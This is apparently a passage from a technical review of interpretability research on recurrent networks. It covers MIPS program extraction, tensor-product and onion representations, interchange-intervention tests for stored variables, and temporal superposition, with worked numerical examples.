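A lattice doesn't have a unique basis, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Multiplying a basis by any whole-number matrix with determinant 1 or −1 gives another basis for the same lattice. In the two-unit repeat-copy network, for example, the state (7, 5) has coordinates 2 and 3 along the slots, but its coordinates along the original units, 7 and 5, are whole numbers too. Choosing the shortest basis vectors would lead back to those units, each of which mixes the two inputs. Whole-number coordinates are therefore not enough to show that a coordinate holds a single stored item.

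For a linear f, a simpler procedure uses the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on as the basis and keeps the longest ones. It uses the same propagation as the variable-memory algorithm but starts from the input weights instead of the readout. When old inputs drop out of memory, the later vectors shrink to nearly zero, so the vectors' lengths also show how many slots there are.

A network that stores b bits has 2ᵇ clusters of hidden states. These don't always form a parallelogram, so MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so the search is impractical beyond three bits.

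The network is now a table of integers or bits, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for short formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, it compares several correct logical formulas and takes the shortest. For integers, if the function is linear, it fits a linear formula and rounds the coefficients. Otherwise it tries all formulas of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value, and accepts one that fits 100 data points.

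### Two programs for Sum_Last5

In Sum_Last5, the network receives one number per step and must output the sum of the latest five. Michaud and colleagues' *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) prints two programs that MIPS extracts for this task, one with the coordinate changes and one without. (The preprint's caption labels both programs "top", and the journal version corrects this.) Each program has five variables, a to e. The table gives the new value of each variable in terms of the old ones and the input x, and the output line uses the new values.

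| | With coordinate changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| New a | x | −b + c + 190 |
| New b | a | b − c − d − e + x + 480 |
| New c | b | b − e + 8 |
| New d | c | −b + e − x + 472 |
| New e | d | a + b − e − 187 |
| Output | a + b + c + d + e | −d + 483 |

In the middle column, storage and composition are on separate lines. One line reads the input, four lines each copy a value one place along, and the output line composes the five values by adding them. No slot stores the sum because no later step needs it.

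The program on the right is also correct. It starts from a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483 and e = 0. After the inputs 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5, the two programs hold the following values, where x₁ is the newest input and x₅ the oldest.

| | With changes | Contents | Without | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | x₁ | 193 | 198 − x₂ − x₃ |
| b | 2 | x₂ | 6 | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 11 |
| c | 3 | x₃ | 7 | x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 3 |
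| d | 1 | x₄ | 468 | 483 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) |
| e | 4 | x₅ | 6 | x₂ + x₅ |

Both programs output 15. The untidy one retains all the information. For example, b + d − 472 recovers x₂ = 2. Apart from the constants, an integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 converts one set of variables into the other, so they are two bases for the same lattice. The lattice finder alone does not favor the readable basis. The Jordan and Toeplitz steps lead to it by requiring W to be a chain and the input to enter at one end.

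Liao credits the Jordan step with simplifying the recurrent lines, and the Toeplitz and bias steps with reducing the occurrences of x and the number of terms in the output. In the printed programs, the recurrent lines shrink from 20 terms to five, but the output line grows from one variable to five because d already held the sum in the untidy program. Any saving in the output must be relative to an intermediate version that isn't printed.

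For tasks like this one, the readable program is less specific to the particular network than it seems. Once W is a chain of five and the input enters only at its start, U must contain the output's weights on the last five inputs, which here are all 1. Every five-dimensional linear network that solves the task exactly therefore yields this program, whatever its trained weights. A regression of the outputs on the last five inputs would have found the same rule. The coordinate changes give a faithful and readable description of the computation, but they don't show that training favoured these slots over other coordinates.

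MIPS does not always produce such tidy code. The appendix lists the generated programs, and its version of Sum_Last5 is again the untidy one, with slightly different starting values. In the program for the sum of the last two numbers, one variable holds 99 minus the newest input and the other already holds the sum.

### What MIPS solved

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The journal version lists the kind of regression each task required, which explains most of the successes and failures.

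| Final step | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 |
| Symbolic regression on integers | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

MIPS solves nearly all the linear tasks but does poorly on nonlinear integer ones. Even one of the five tasks it solved by symbolic regression, subtracting the previous number from the current one, is linear. The benchmark also favours MIPS because Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

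The Boolean successes are more impressive, since a linear interaction matrix can't describe multiplying or comparing stored bits. For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters representing two bits, and MIPS recovered the method taught in school. One bit holds the output digit, and the other holds the carry, which becomes 1 when at least two of the old carry and the two input digits are 1. Michaud and colleagues translated this program by hand into Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that it is correct for all inputs of ten bits, which a trained network's test score can't guarantee.

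Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. These figures are now only of historical interest, since they don't measure current language models. The comparison was rough even then, because GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-number lists and had three attempts, while MIPS trained its networks on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. GPT-4 Turbo also failed to add the last two or three numbers but succeeded with the last four, five, six and seven, which suggests that luck played a part. The researchers claimed only that MIPS solved some tasks GPT-4 Turbo missed, not that it outperformed language models.

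### Why the other tasks failed

Some failures come from noise and nonlinearity. For example, when the task is to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, the hidden states are close to a lattice, but the autoencoder assigns a few of them the wrong integers. The symbolic search then fails because it requires an exact fit, though a person could still guess the rule from the table. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers.

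Other networks, trained to report the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities rather than a finite set of states. A list of integers can't capture these quantities, so MIPS would need variables with fractional values to handle them.

Adding a small L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the training error sometimes helped by aligning the lattice with the axes. For example, rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares is still 1, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. For vectors of the same length, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest along the axes, even though the architecture treats all directions alike. Michaud and colleagues give no figures for how often this worked.

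Without such help, they found that networks usually stored n integers linearly in n dimensions, along directions that were not orthogonal. They suggest this is because non-orthogonal encodings far outnumber orthogonal ones, and a linear readout handles both equally well. If the same holds for Elman networks, the first step of the variable-memory algorithm would usually be unreliable, because it takes the readout's pseudoinverse as a slot, which works reliably only when the slots are orthogonal.

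### Extraction without a lattice

Later work has mostly avoided the search for integer coordinates. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats each hidden state of a recurrent network as a state of a finite automaton, a machine defined by a list of states and the transitions between them. It merges states once the network maps them to the same activity for every possible next input. This doesn't require a lattice or a choice of basis, but a list of states doesn't separate the variables that the network stores. A network that holds five digits from 0 to 9 has 100,000 states, which the five variables of Sum_Last5 describe in a few lines.

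*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) also turns hidden activity into discrete symbols. A look-up table from these symbols to the inputs decoded the test set perfectly for a simple recurrent network trained on sequences containing the repeated chunk ABCD. The table identifies the current input but doesn't provide a rule for computing the next state.

The closest successor, *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), changes the architecture instead of the coordinates. Its Discrete Transformer keeps every intermediate result as a separate number rather than adding results into a shared vector. Attention can only fetch earlier values, and small networks, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic. During training, the choice of which values to read gradually becomes all-or-nothing. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each small network.

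Zhang and colleagues report performance comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks the two methods share, and their method also handles continuous intermediate values, where MIPS fails. The method separates storage from composition by design, so there is no hidden basis to recover. For the same reason, it can't explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from trained transformers and rewrites each whole network as a program in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It then uses causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the behaviour. On small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, this often recovered a simple program when the network also worked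 on inputs longer than those in training. The interventions tie the program to the network's internal computation, not just to its outputs as MIPS's 100% accuracy requirement does.

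## Testing whether variables sit in linear slots, 2018 to 2025

Karuvally et al. and Michaud et al. derived new coordinates from a network's weights and states, then interpreted them. Other researchers first name the variables, such as "the digit in position 3", and then test whether part of the hidden state behaves as that variable should. These tests include an intervention, which the variable-memory work lacked.

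### Hidden states as sums of items and positions

An early version of this approach comes from McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They tested an idea that Smolensky published in 1990, that a vector can represent a sequence by binding each item to its position and adding up the results. Each item has a vector f and each position has a vector r. Their tensor product r ⊗ f is the table of all products of their entries, so r = (1, 2) and f = (3, 5) give a table with rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). McCoy and colleagues approximate the hidden state as

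h ≈ M · flatten(r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂ + …)

where "flatten" writes the rows of the table one after another as a single vector, and M is a learned matrix.

If the position vectors are linearly independent, this is a slot model in a different notation. M can absorb a change of basis that turns the position vectors into (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Row i of the table then holds item i alone, and a separate block of M's columns maps it into the hidden state, as the block Ψᵢ does for a variable memory. However, the blocks need not be independent of each other, so a good fit shows that the items' contributions add up but doesn't guarantee that they can be separated.

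In the main experiments, one GRU read up to six digits and passed its final 60-unit hidden state to a second GRU, the decoder, which wrote out the answer. The networks learned to copy, reverse or sort the digits, or to interleave them by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. McCoy and colleagues then fitted the item vectors, the position vectors and M to the hidden states, fed the approximations to the unchanged decoder, and measured how often its answers were still right, which they call the substitution accuracy. The fit uses only the hidden states, so a high score is not guaranteed.

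They compared six ways of defining a digit's position. The first five used its place from the left, its place from the right, both together, its two neighbours, or its place in a tree built from the digits. The sixth gave every digit the same position, so the order was lost.

| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
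| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The first two rows make sense because the decoder must begin with the first digit when copying and the last digit when reversing, and it helps if the digit it begins with is always in the same place, whatever the sequence's length. A shift register counts from the right, so it suits reversal better than copying, and the copying networks here look more like the fixed-slot networks of Wang and colleagues. With a fixed number of inputs, as in the tasks of Karuvally and colleagues, counting from the left and counting from the right would be indistinguishable at the end of the input phase.

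The results in the "both" column are less impressive because that scheme has far more vectors to fit with. Sequences of one to six digits have 21 different pairs of left and right places, but only six places counted from one end. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and on that task the scheme without order did almost as well as the rest, which suggests that the networks had discarded it.

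The decoder influenced the code more than the encoder did. Tree positions generally fit networks with a tree-shaped decoder best. When the encoder and decoder both ran in two directions, no scheme scored above 0.18 on copying, though these networks also copied only 83% of sequences correctly. On reversal, the substitution accuracy was 0.99 with M and 0.0002 without it, even though item vectors of length 10 and position vectors of length 6 give a flattened table of 60 entries, which could match the units directly. The sum of bound items therefore exists only in a basis other than that of the units.

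Results were much weaker outside these synthetic tasks. McCoy and colleagues analysed four published sentence encoders and found that, on most tests, an approximation that ignored word order was about as good as one that used any position scheme.

### Learning the positions as well

All six schemes were guesses, and the right scheme for a harder task may not be obvious. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to assign the positions. This network reads the input words and gives each one a position vector from a learned dictionary of 50, with a penalty that favors using a single entry per word.

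They applied it to a GRU with 100 units that turned commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (turn left twice, then jump) with 98.47% accuracy on new commands. Of the hand-made schemes, the neighbours scheme had the highest substitution accuracy, at 44%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. The learned positions reached 94.83%, or 92.44% when each word had to have exactly one position and the approximation was refitted.

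The learned positions followed regular patterns. Position 30 held only the word "and", and position 17 appeared only in commands containing "after". Position 8 marked the last word before "after", and position 46 marked the last word of the whole command. Soulos and colleagues wrote down rules for assigning positions, and these rules matched the learned assignments for 98.7% of the test commands.

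Soulos and colleagues also edited single words. They took the hidden state for "jump opposite left", subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its position, and added the vector for "around" in the same position. The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left". Its accuracy remained high after several such edits in a row. This is better evidence than substituting the whole state, because it shows that each word's contribution has the expected effect by itself. The variables are not fully independent, though, because a word's position can depend on the other words. When an edit changed the positions of other words, they had to update those as well.

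### Swapping a variable between two runs

Fitting the hidden state accounts for all of its variation, including variation that the network never uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, instead chose the coordinates by their effect on the output. Their method, distributed alignment search, has four steps:

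1. Write a short program that solves the task and has named variables.
2. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Rotate both hidden states with a matrix R, replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention.
3. Work out what the program would output if the variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network gives that output, without changing the network's weights.
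4. Report the share of swaps in which the network and the program agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two units hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Suppose we try to transfer the first input from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 1). The program then has true and true, so the answer should change from false to true.

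The units are (−0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.60, 1.28) in the source run. Copying unit 1 across gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 0.26 below the threshold of 1.8, so the network still outputs "false". Rotating both original states back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate across then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 0.08 above the threshold, so the network outputs "true". An experimenter who swapped only single units would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't represent its first input separately.

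A rotation is also limited because it keeps the swapped directions at right angles to the rest, and the slots (2, 1) and (1, 1) of the two-unit repeat-copy network are not at right angles. For example, a base that holds 2 and 3 has the state (7, 5), and a source that holds 4 and 1 has the state (9, 5). Transferring slot 1 from the source to the base should produce (11, 7), the state for 4 and 3.

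- Swapping the component along slot 1's own direction gives (8.6, 5.8). This leaves slot 2 at 3, but slot 1 holds 2.8 instead of 4.
- Swapping the component at right angles to slot 2 gives (8, 4). Slot 1 now correctly holds 4, but slot 2 has changed from 3 to 0.

No single direction gets both right. Allowing any invertible matrix instead of only rotations solves the problem, since Ψ⁻¹ turns the two states into (2, 3) and (4, 1), making the swap exact. But it also gives the search many more ways to succeed.

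Geiger and colleagues tested trained networks on a task with two pairs of objects, w and x, and y and z. The network must report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. In a feed-forward network with 16 units per layer, swapping eight rotated coordinates of the first layer transferred the variables "w equals x" and "y equals z" with an accuracy of 1.00. Swapping groups of raw units reached at most 0.60 in a direct search, and 0.73 with the units closest to the learned rotation. The part that held "w equals x" could not be split further to isolate the identity of w.

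A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave a different result. A subspace passed the swap test for the relation between two words, such as "taxi" entailing "car", but a second rotation split it into parts for the individual words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words separately and might not have computed their relation at that point. Swapping both words also swaps any relation between them, so the test cannot show whether a subspace encodes the relation or only the words without further analysis of the subspace.

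The user also had to choose how many coordinates to give each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this manual choice with a mask that gradient descent learns along with the rotation.

### Onion codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues applied the swap test to a task close to repeat copy. A GRU read one to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30, then a start signal, and had to reproduce the sequence once. During recall, it received its previous output as input. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, and even the smallest, with 48 units, reproduced 95% of sequences without a mistake.

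They first tested whether each position has its own linear subspace. A learned rotation turned the final hidden state into new coordinates, and a learned table assigned each coordinate to one position or to none. The test swapped the coordinates for a random selection of positions between two sequences and required the whole output to be correct. They then ran the same test for neighbouring pairs of symbols instead of single positions. A network that receives its last output as input could find the stored pair that begins with that symbol and output the pair's second symbol, though it would need an extra mechanism when a symbol occurs twice.

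| Percentage correct | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swapping pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Editing by magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Networks with 512 or 1,024 units have a linear slot for each position. With 256 units, each slot holds a pair. The paper's introduction lists 128 units among the sizes with position-specific subspaces, but the measured accuracies don't support this. With 48 or 64 units, neither kind of linear slot explains anything.

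A GRU updates each unit as h(t) = (1 − z)·h(t−1) + z·u, where u is a new candidate value and z is a gate between 0 and 1. In the largest networks, gates closed sharply and at different times, so each group of units kept a different symbol. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed together and gradually, so every unit stored each new symbol at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues concluded from this that the 64-unit networks encode a symbol's position by its magnitude, and called this an onion representation.

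A toy version from their appendix can be worked by hand. Give the symbols a, b and c the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiply the scale by 0.4 at each step. The sequence b, a, b becomes

1·(0, 1, 0) + 0.4·(1, 0, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1, 0) = (0.4, 1.16, 0)

The largest entry belongs to b, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input and subtracts it at scale 1, leaving (0.4, 0.16, 0). Now a has the largest entry, so the network outputs a. Subtracting 0.4·a leaves (0, 0.16, 0), which gives the final b. With any factor below 0.5, all the later symbols together weigh less than the current one, so the current symbol always has the largest entry.

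No linear swap can isolate a position in this code. Changing the first symbol from a to c moves the state by c − a, and changing the second symbol from a to c moves it by 0.4(c − a), which points in the same direction. A linear map that keeps the second change must also keep the first. But the state is still a sum of items bound to positions, with a number in place of each position vector, so a tensor-product decomposition could fit it perfectly. The substitution test of McCoy and colleagues therefore checks whether the state is a sum of contributions from each position, while the swap test checks whether a linear map can separate those contributions.

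To edit an onion representation, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each unit that depends on the position j, mainly through an exponential term γʲ. They replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between the two symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. This worked in 87% of attempts with 64 units, but in only 21% when they held constant the terms that let the scale adapt to position.

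The edit also worked well on the large networks, which do have linear slots, so its success alone is not evidence of an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that scales fitted separately for every unit can imitate gates that close one after another. The evidence for onions in the small networks is a combination of results. Linear swaps fail, and so do attempts to read the whole sequence from the hidden state at once. For the 64-unit networks, a linear reader recovered 1% of sequences and a small feed-forward network 4%. A new GRU decoder recovered 25% without its own outputs as input and 98% with them. A reader that peeled off one layer at a time recovered 97%.

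### Is it only a shortage of room?

Onions may occur only in networks that are too small for slots, since they disappeared once there was enough space. Csordás and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations and largely agree with the reasoning. They estimate that a linear code would need 300 directions, one for each combination of symbol and position (30 symbols and nine positions actually make 270), while an onion needs only 30 directions at different scales. They add that large language models may be similarly short of space, because they represent far more features than they have dimensions.

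The estimate overstates the shortage, because different symbols do not need independent directions. Five numbers that are each −1 or 1 have 32 combinations, enough for 30 symbols, so nine linear slots fit into 45 dimensions and could in principle fit even in the 48-unit networks.

A control experiment from the same paper shows that network size alone does not explain the onion solution. Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that received only a blank symbol during recall. With 64 units, these solved the task perfectly, pair swaps worked on 95% of attempts, and a linear reader recovered 89% of sequences. So 64 units were enough for a mostly linear solution, and networks of that size used the onion only when they received their own outputs as input. Feedback makes peeling easy, and a small hidden state then favors it. The Elman network that put 80 bits into 63 directions received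 only zeros during recall, so this particular kind of onion is unlikely to explain why its slots were unreadable.

Whether a network can use an onion also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion's items can be read only from the outside in, or in reverse, so it wouldn't work for a network that must produce the fifth item on request. Precision is another limit. At a factor of 0.4 per step, the ninth item has a scale of about 0.0007, smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in the 16-bit format that the networks could use. Csordás and colleagues guess that the networks get around this by spreading the code over many redundant units. The reply is right that networks with ample room tend to use slots, but finding no slots in a small network with feedback doesn't show that it stores nothing systematic.

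### Counting in recurrent networks

Positions in a sequence are unusually simple variables. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for a count, a variable that never appears in the input. GRUs and LSTMs received 1 to 20 demonstration symbols, then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. All the networks analysed were more than 99% accurate.

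Grant and colleagues compared two programs. The up-down program has one Count variable, which rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and a Phase variable, which records which part is under way. The up-up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

When the demonstration and response symbols were different, rotated swaps supported the up-down program. Replacing the network's Count with one from another run made it produce the number of responses that the program predicted. The first two principal components of one GRU's state were also consistent with the program. The state moved along a line as the count rose, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line. Single units were again misleading. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the predicted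 behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

The Count is less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. This may be partly because the networks and the learned rotations had seen small numbers more often, since a sequence of 15 symbols passes through all the smaller counts. Swaps also worked better in wider GRUs. Grant and colleagues suspect that with more dimensions, the subspaces for different variables are more likely to be at right angles, which a rotation requires. Csordás and colleagues also found a trend towards linear slots in larger networks, though on very different tasks.

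This account did not hold when the task changed slightly. When the same symbol served for demonstration and response, rotated swaps on GRUs did poorly for both programs. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with an invertible linear map plus a constant offset, so the variables no longer had to be at right angles. Accuracy rose above 95% for both the up-down and up-up programs.

Grant and colleagues suggest that this happens because Count is the difference of the two separate counts, so a linear map can compute it from them. The two counts can't be recovered from Count alone, since a Count of 3 could come from three demonstrations and no responses, or from eight and five. A network that passes swaps for both separate counts must therefore carry more than the difference, and a network that carries both counts will pass swaps for Count whether or not it uses Count in its computation.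 They don't claim that these GRUs have a distinct Count variable, only that a linear map can recover one that can be used to control the output. The map fit a third program less well, with an accuracy of 72.2% on networks trained with different symbols and 89.4% on those trained with the same symbol.

### How flexible may the map be?

A rotation is too strict for the two-unit repeat-copy network, and a general linear map can't isolate an onion's layers. The natural next step is to allow nonlinear maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any network with any program that gives the same answers.

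Two of the conditions indicate why. One is that different inputs leave different hidden states, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from the state, compute the program's variables itself, and output them as coordinates. The other is that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some hidden state, so after a swap, the inverse map can output a state that leads to whatever answer the program predicts. In that case the map does the computation, using the network for little more than a unique label for each input.

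Experiments showed that this problem also occurs in practice. On the pair-matching task of Geiger and colleagues, nonlinear maps reached over 80% swap accuracy in networks with random weights. In randomly initialised language models, they reached 100% on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though the models had learned nothing and so could not have contained such a variable.

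Rotations are much safer, but they can still give false positives. Geiger and colleagues had run their own search on random networks and found nothing in small ones. Swap accuracy rose, however, once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random space contains some direction with almost any desired effect. A swap may also create a hidden state that the network never reaches by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. The output could then change as predicted, but through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

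Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. But they found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one under the same kind of map is more informative than either network's accuracy alone.

By that standard, the onion result is better supported than its nonlinearity suggests. For a 64-unit network, the onion edit has about 2,200 learned numbers, consisting of 30 symbol vectors and four scaling terms per unit. The rotation that failed has 2,016 free parameters, plus 640 entries in its table of positions, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the onion edit's success. The edit had a specific form based on the gates, and a matching reader confirmed it. Fitting the edit to untrained GRUs would still be a useful control.

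No one knows whether anything similar happens in large models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained language model. This is weak evidence that such codes don't exist, because most searches have used linear maps.

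## When there are more stored items than dimensions, 2024 to 2026

An n-dimensional hidden state has n coordinates in every basis, so if a network stores more than n numbers in it, no change of basis can give each number its own coordinate. At least one of the storage directions must be a weighted sum of the others. For example, if a network stores three numbers in a plane along the directions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the state (1, 1) could mean a 1 stored along the second direction, or 0.5 along the first and 1 along the third. No readout of any kind can distinguish the two.

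A network can still store more than n items in n dimensions if some combinations rarely or never occur. Onion codes rely on each item coming from a short list of symbols. Superposition usually relies on sparsity, where most of the stored values are zero at any moment. To interpret a superposed state, a reader needs more directions than a basis contains and a way to work out which few are active.

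### An input changes direction as it ages

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied how recurrent networks arrange such directions when the shortage of space comes from memory. Most of their networks have two units and receive one number x(t) per step. The linear version is

h(t) = W_h h(t−1) + w_x x(t)

y(t) = w_y · h(t)

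The state is a sum of past inputs, as in White and colleagues' linear network. An input that is s steps old lies along w_s = W_hˢ w_x, so it generally moves to a new direction at every step.

In the k-delay task, the network must output x(t−k) at every step while new inputs keep arriving. It needs k + 1 directions, with w_k for the input due now and w₀ to w_(k−1) for the inputs due later. Sharma and colleagues call it temporal superposition when memory demands force more directions into the hidden state than it has dimensions.

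A linear network can't do the task perfectly when it must store more items than it has dimensions, because of White and colleagues' limit of one number per dimension. Its errors depend on a_s = w_y · w_s, the output that an input of 1 produces after s steps. Perfect performance would require a_k = 1 and every other a_s = 0.

Unlike in repeat copy, the network also has to remove old inputs. Sharma and colleagues prove that the average error stays finite on ever-longer sequences only if every eigenvalue of W_h has a magnitude below 1, apart from weights so finely balanced that training would never find them. All the directions in such a network are transient, so step 3 of the variable-memory algorithm would discard them all, including those that hold the memory.

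### The four terms of the loss

To calculate the expected error, Sharma and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent and that each is nonzero with probability p. The nonzero inputs have mean μ and mean square ν. (The main text calls ν the variance, but the derivation uses the mean square.) After the first k steps, the expected squared error at each step is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Formula | What lowers it |
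|---|---|---|
| Task | pν(a_k − 1)² | Reading the due input at full strength |
| Projection interference | pν Σ a_s², over s ≠ k | Small projections at all other ages |
| Mean correction | −2p²μ² Σ a_s, over s ≠ k | Positive projections, which stand in for a missing bias |
| Composition interference | p²μ² Σ a_s a_s′, over s ≠ s′ | Projections of opposite sign, which cancel |

The last two terms disappear if the inputs average zero. They also become negligible for sparse inputs, because p² is then much smaller than p.

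An appendix to the paper rearranges the same sum into a form that is easier to interpret:

(pν − p²μ²) · [(a_k − 1)² + Σ a_s²] + p²μ² · (Σ a_s − 1)²

The sum in square brackets leaves out s = k, and the last sum includes it. The final term is zero when the projections add up to 1, which makes the average output equal the average input. So the mean of the data only constrains the average output, and the rest of the loss penalizes timing errors.

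### Two kinds of interference, worked by hand

Two small networks illustrate both kinds of interference. Each has two units and must output the input from two steps ago, so it needs three directions in a plane. One network rotates its state by 45° per step, using a W_h with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its inputs enter along (2, 0). The other rotates its state by 135° per step, using a W_h with rows (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and its inputs enter along (−2, 0). Both shrink the state by about 29% per step and have the readout (0, 1).

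| Age of input | Direction, 45° network | Projection | Direction, 135° network | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 2 (due now) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.25 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |

Projection interference occurs when the readout responds to an input from the wrong time step. In the 45° network, an input of 1 that arrived one step ago produces an output of 1, as if it had arrived two steps ago.

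Composition interference occurs when the combined effect of several inputs resembles that of another input. After the inputs 1, 0 and 0.5, the 45° network is in the state (0, 1) + 0.5·(2, 0) = (1, 1). The inputs 0, 1 and 0 lead to the same state, so every later output will be the same. A better readout might reduce projection interference, but it can't separate two identical states.

The loss term with this name covers only part of the problem. It is zero whenever the inputs have a mean of zero, because the errors from positive and negative combinations cancel on average. Even then, two different histories can lead to the same state.

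### The region that a ReLU readout ignores

Sharma and colleagues next apply a ReLU to the output and leave the recurrence linear. They call this a state-space model, although it is far simpler than the language models of that name. Because of the ReLU, a direction with a negative projection produces no output by itself. Half of the space is therefore free of projection interference, and the network can keep inputs there until it has to output them.

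With a linear readout, the squared projections at all the wrong ages add up to 1.4 in both example networks. With a ReLU, only positive projections count, and the total falls to about 1.26 in the 45° network and 0.08 in the 135° network. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1 on the same scale, so the ReLU makes the 135° network useful, while the 45° network still does worse than outputting zero unless its readout is weaker.

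This works only if inputs rarely coincide. When the input is always 1, the projections in the 135° network add up to −0.4, so the ReLU always outputs 0. In the 45° network they add up to 2, and halving the readout gives the correct answer.

Networks trained on the task used the corresponding arrangements. The directions from w₀ to w_k spanned about 90° with dense inputs and about 270° with sparse inputs. Sharma and colleagues found that the span changed abruptly between the two as they varied the sparsity, and that the eigenvalues became smaller at the same point. They suspect that cancellation like that in the constant-input example makes the wide arrangement less suitable for dense inputs. In both arrangements, a new input starts at right angles to the readout. It can then reach the readout by turning 90° toward it, or by turning 270° the other way, through the half of the plane where the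 ReLU outputs zero.

The purely linear networks also rotated the short way. On the 3-delay task, training first pulled all the directions towards the readout and then spread them out in order of age. By training step 17,500, the eigenvalues were 0.68 ± 0.37i, which give a rotation of about 29° per time step and 86° over the three steps.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* restricts the approximation to nonnegative inputs, and the free region depends on that restriction. An input of −1 along a direction with projection −1 produces an output of 1. The inputs in repeat copy are −1s and 1s, so they could not use the free region, and they aren't sparse either. Something else probably allowed one of Karuvally and colleagues' networks to recall 80 bits with 63 persistent directions.

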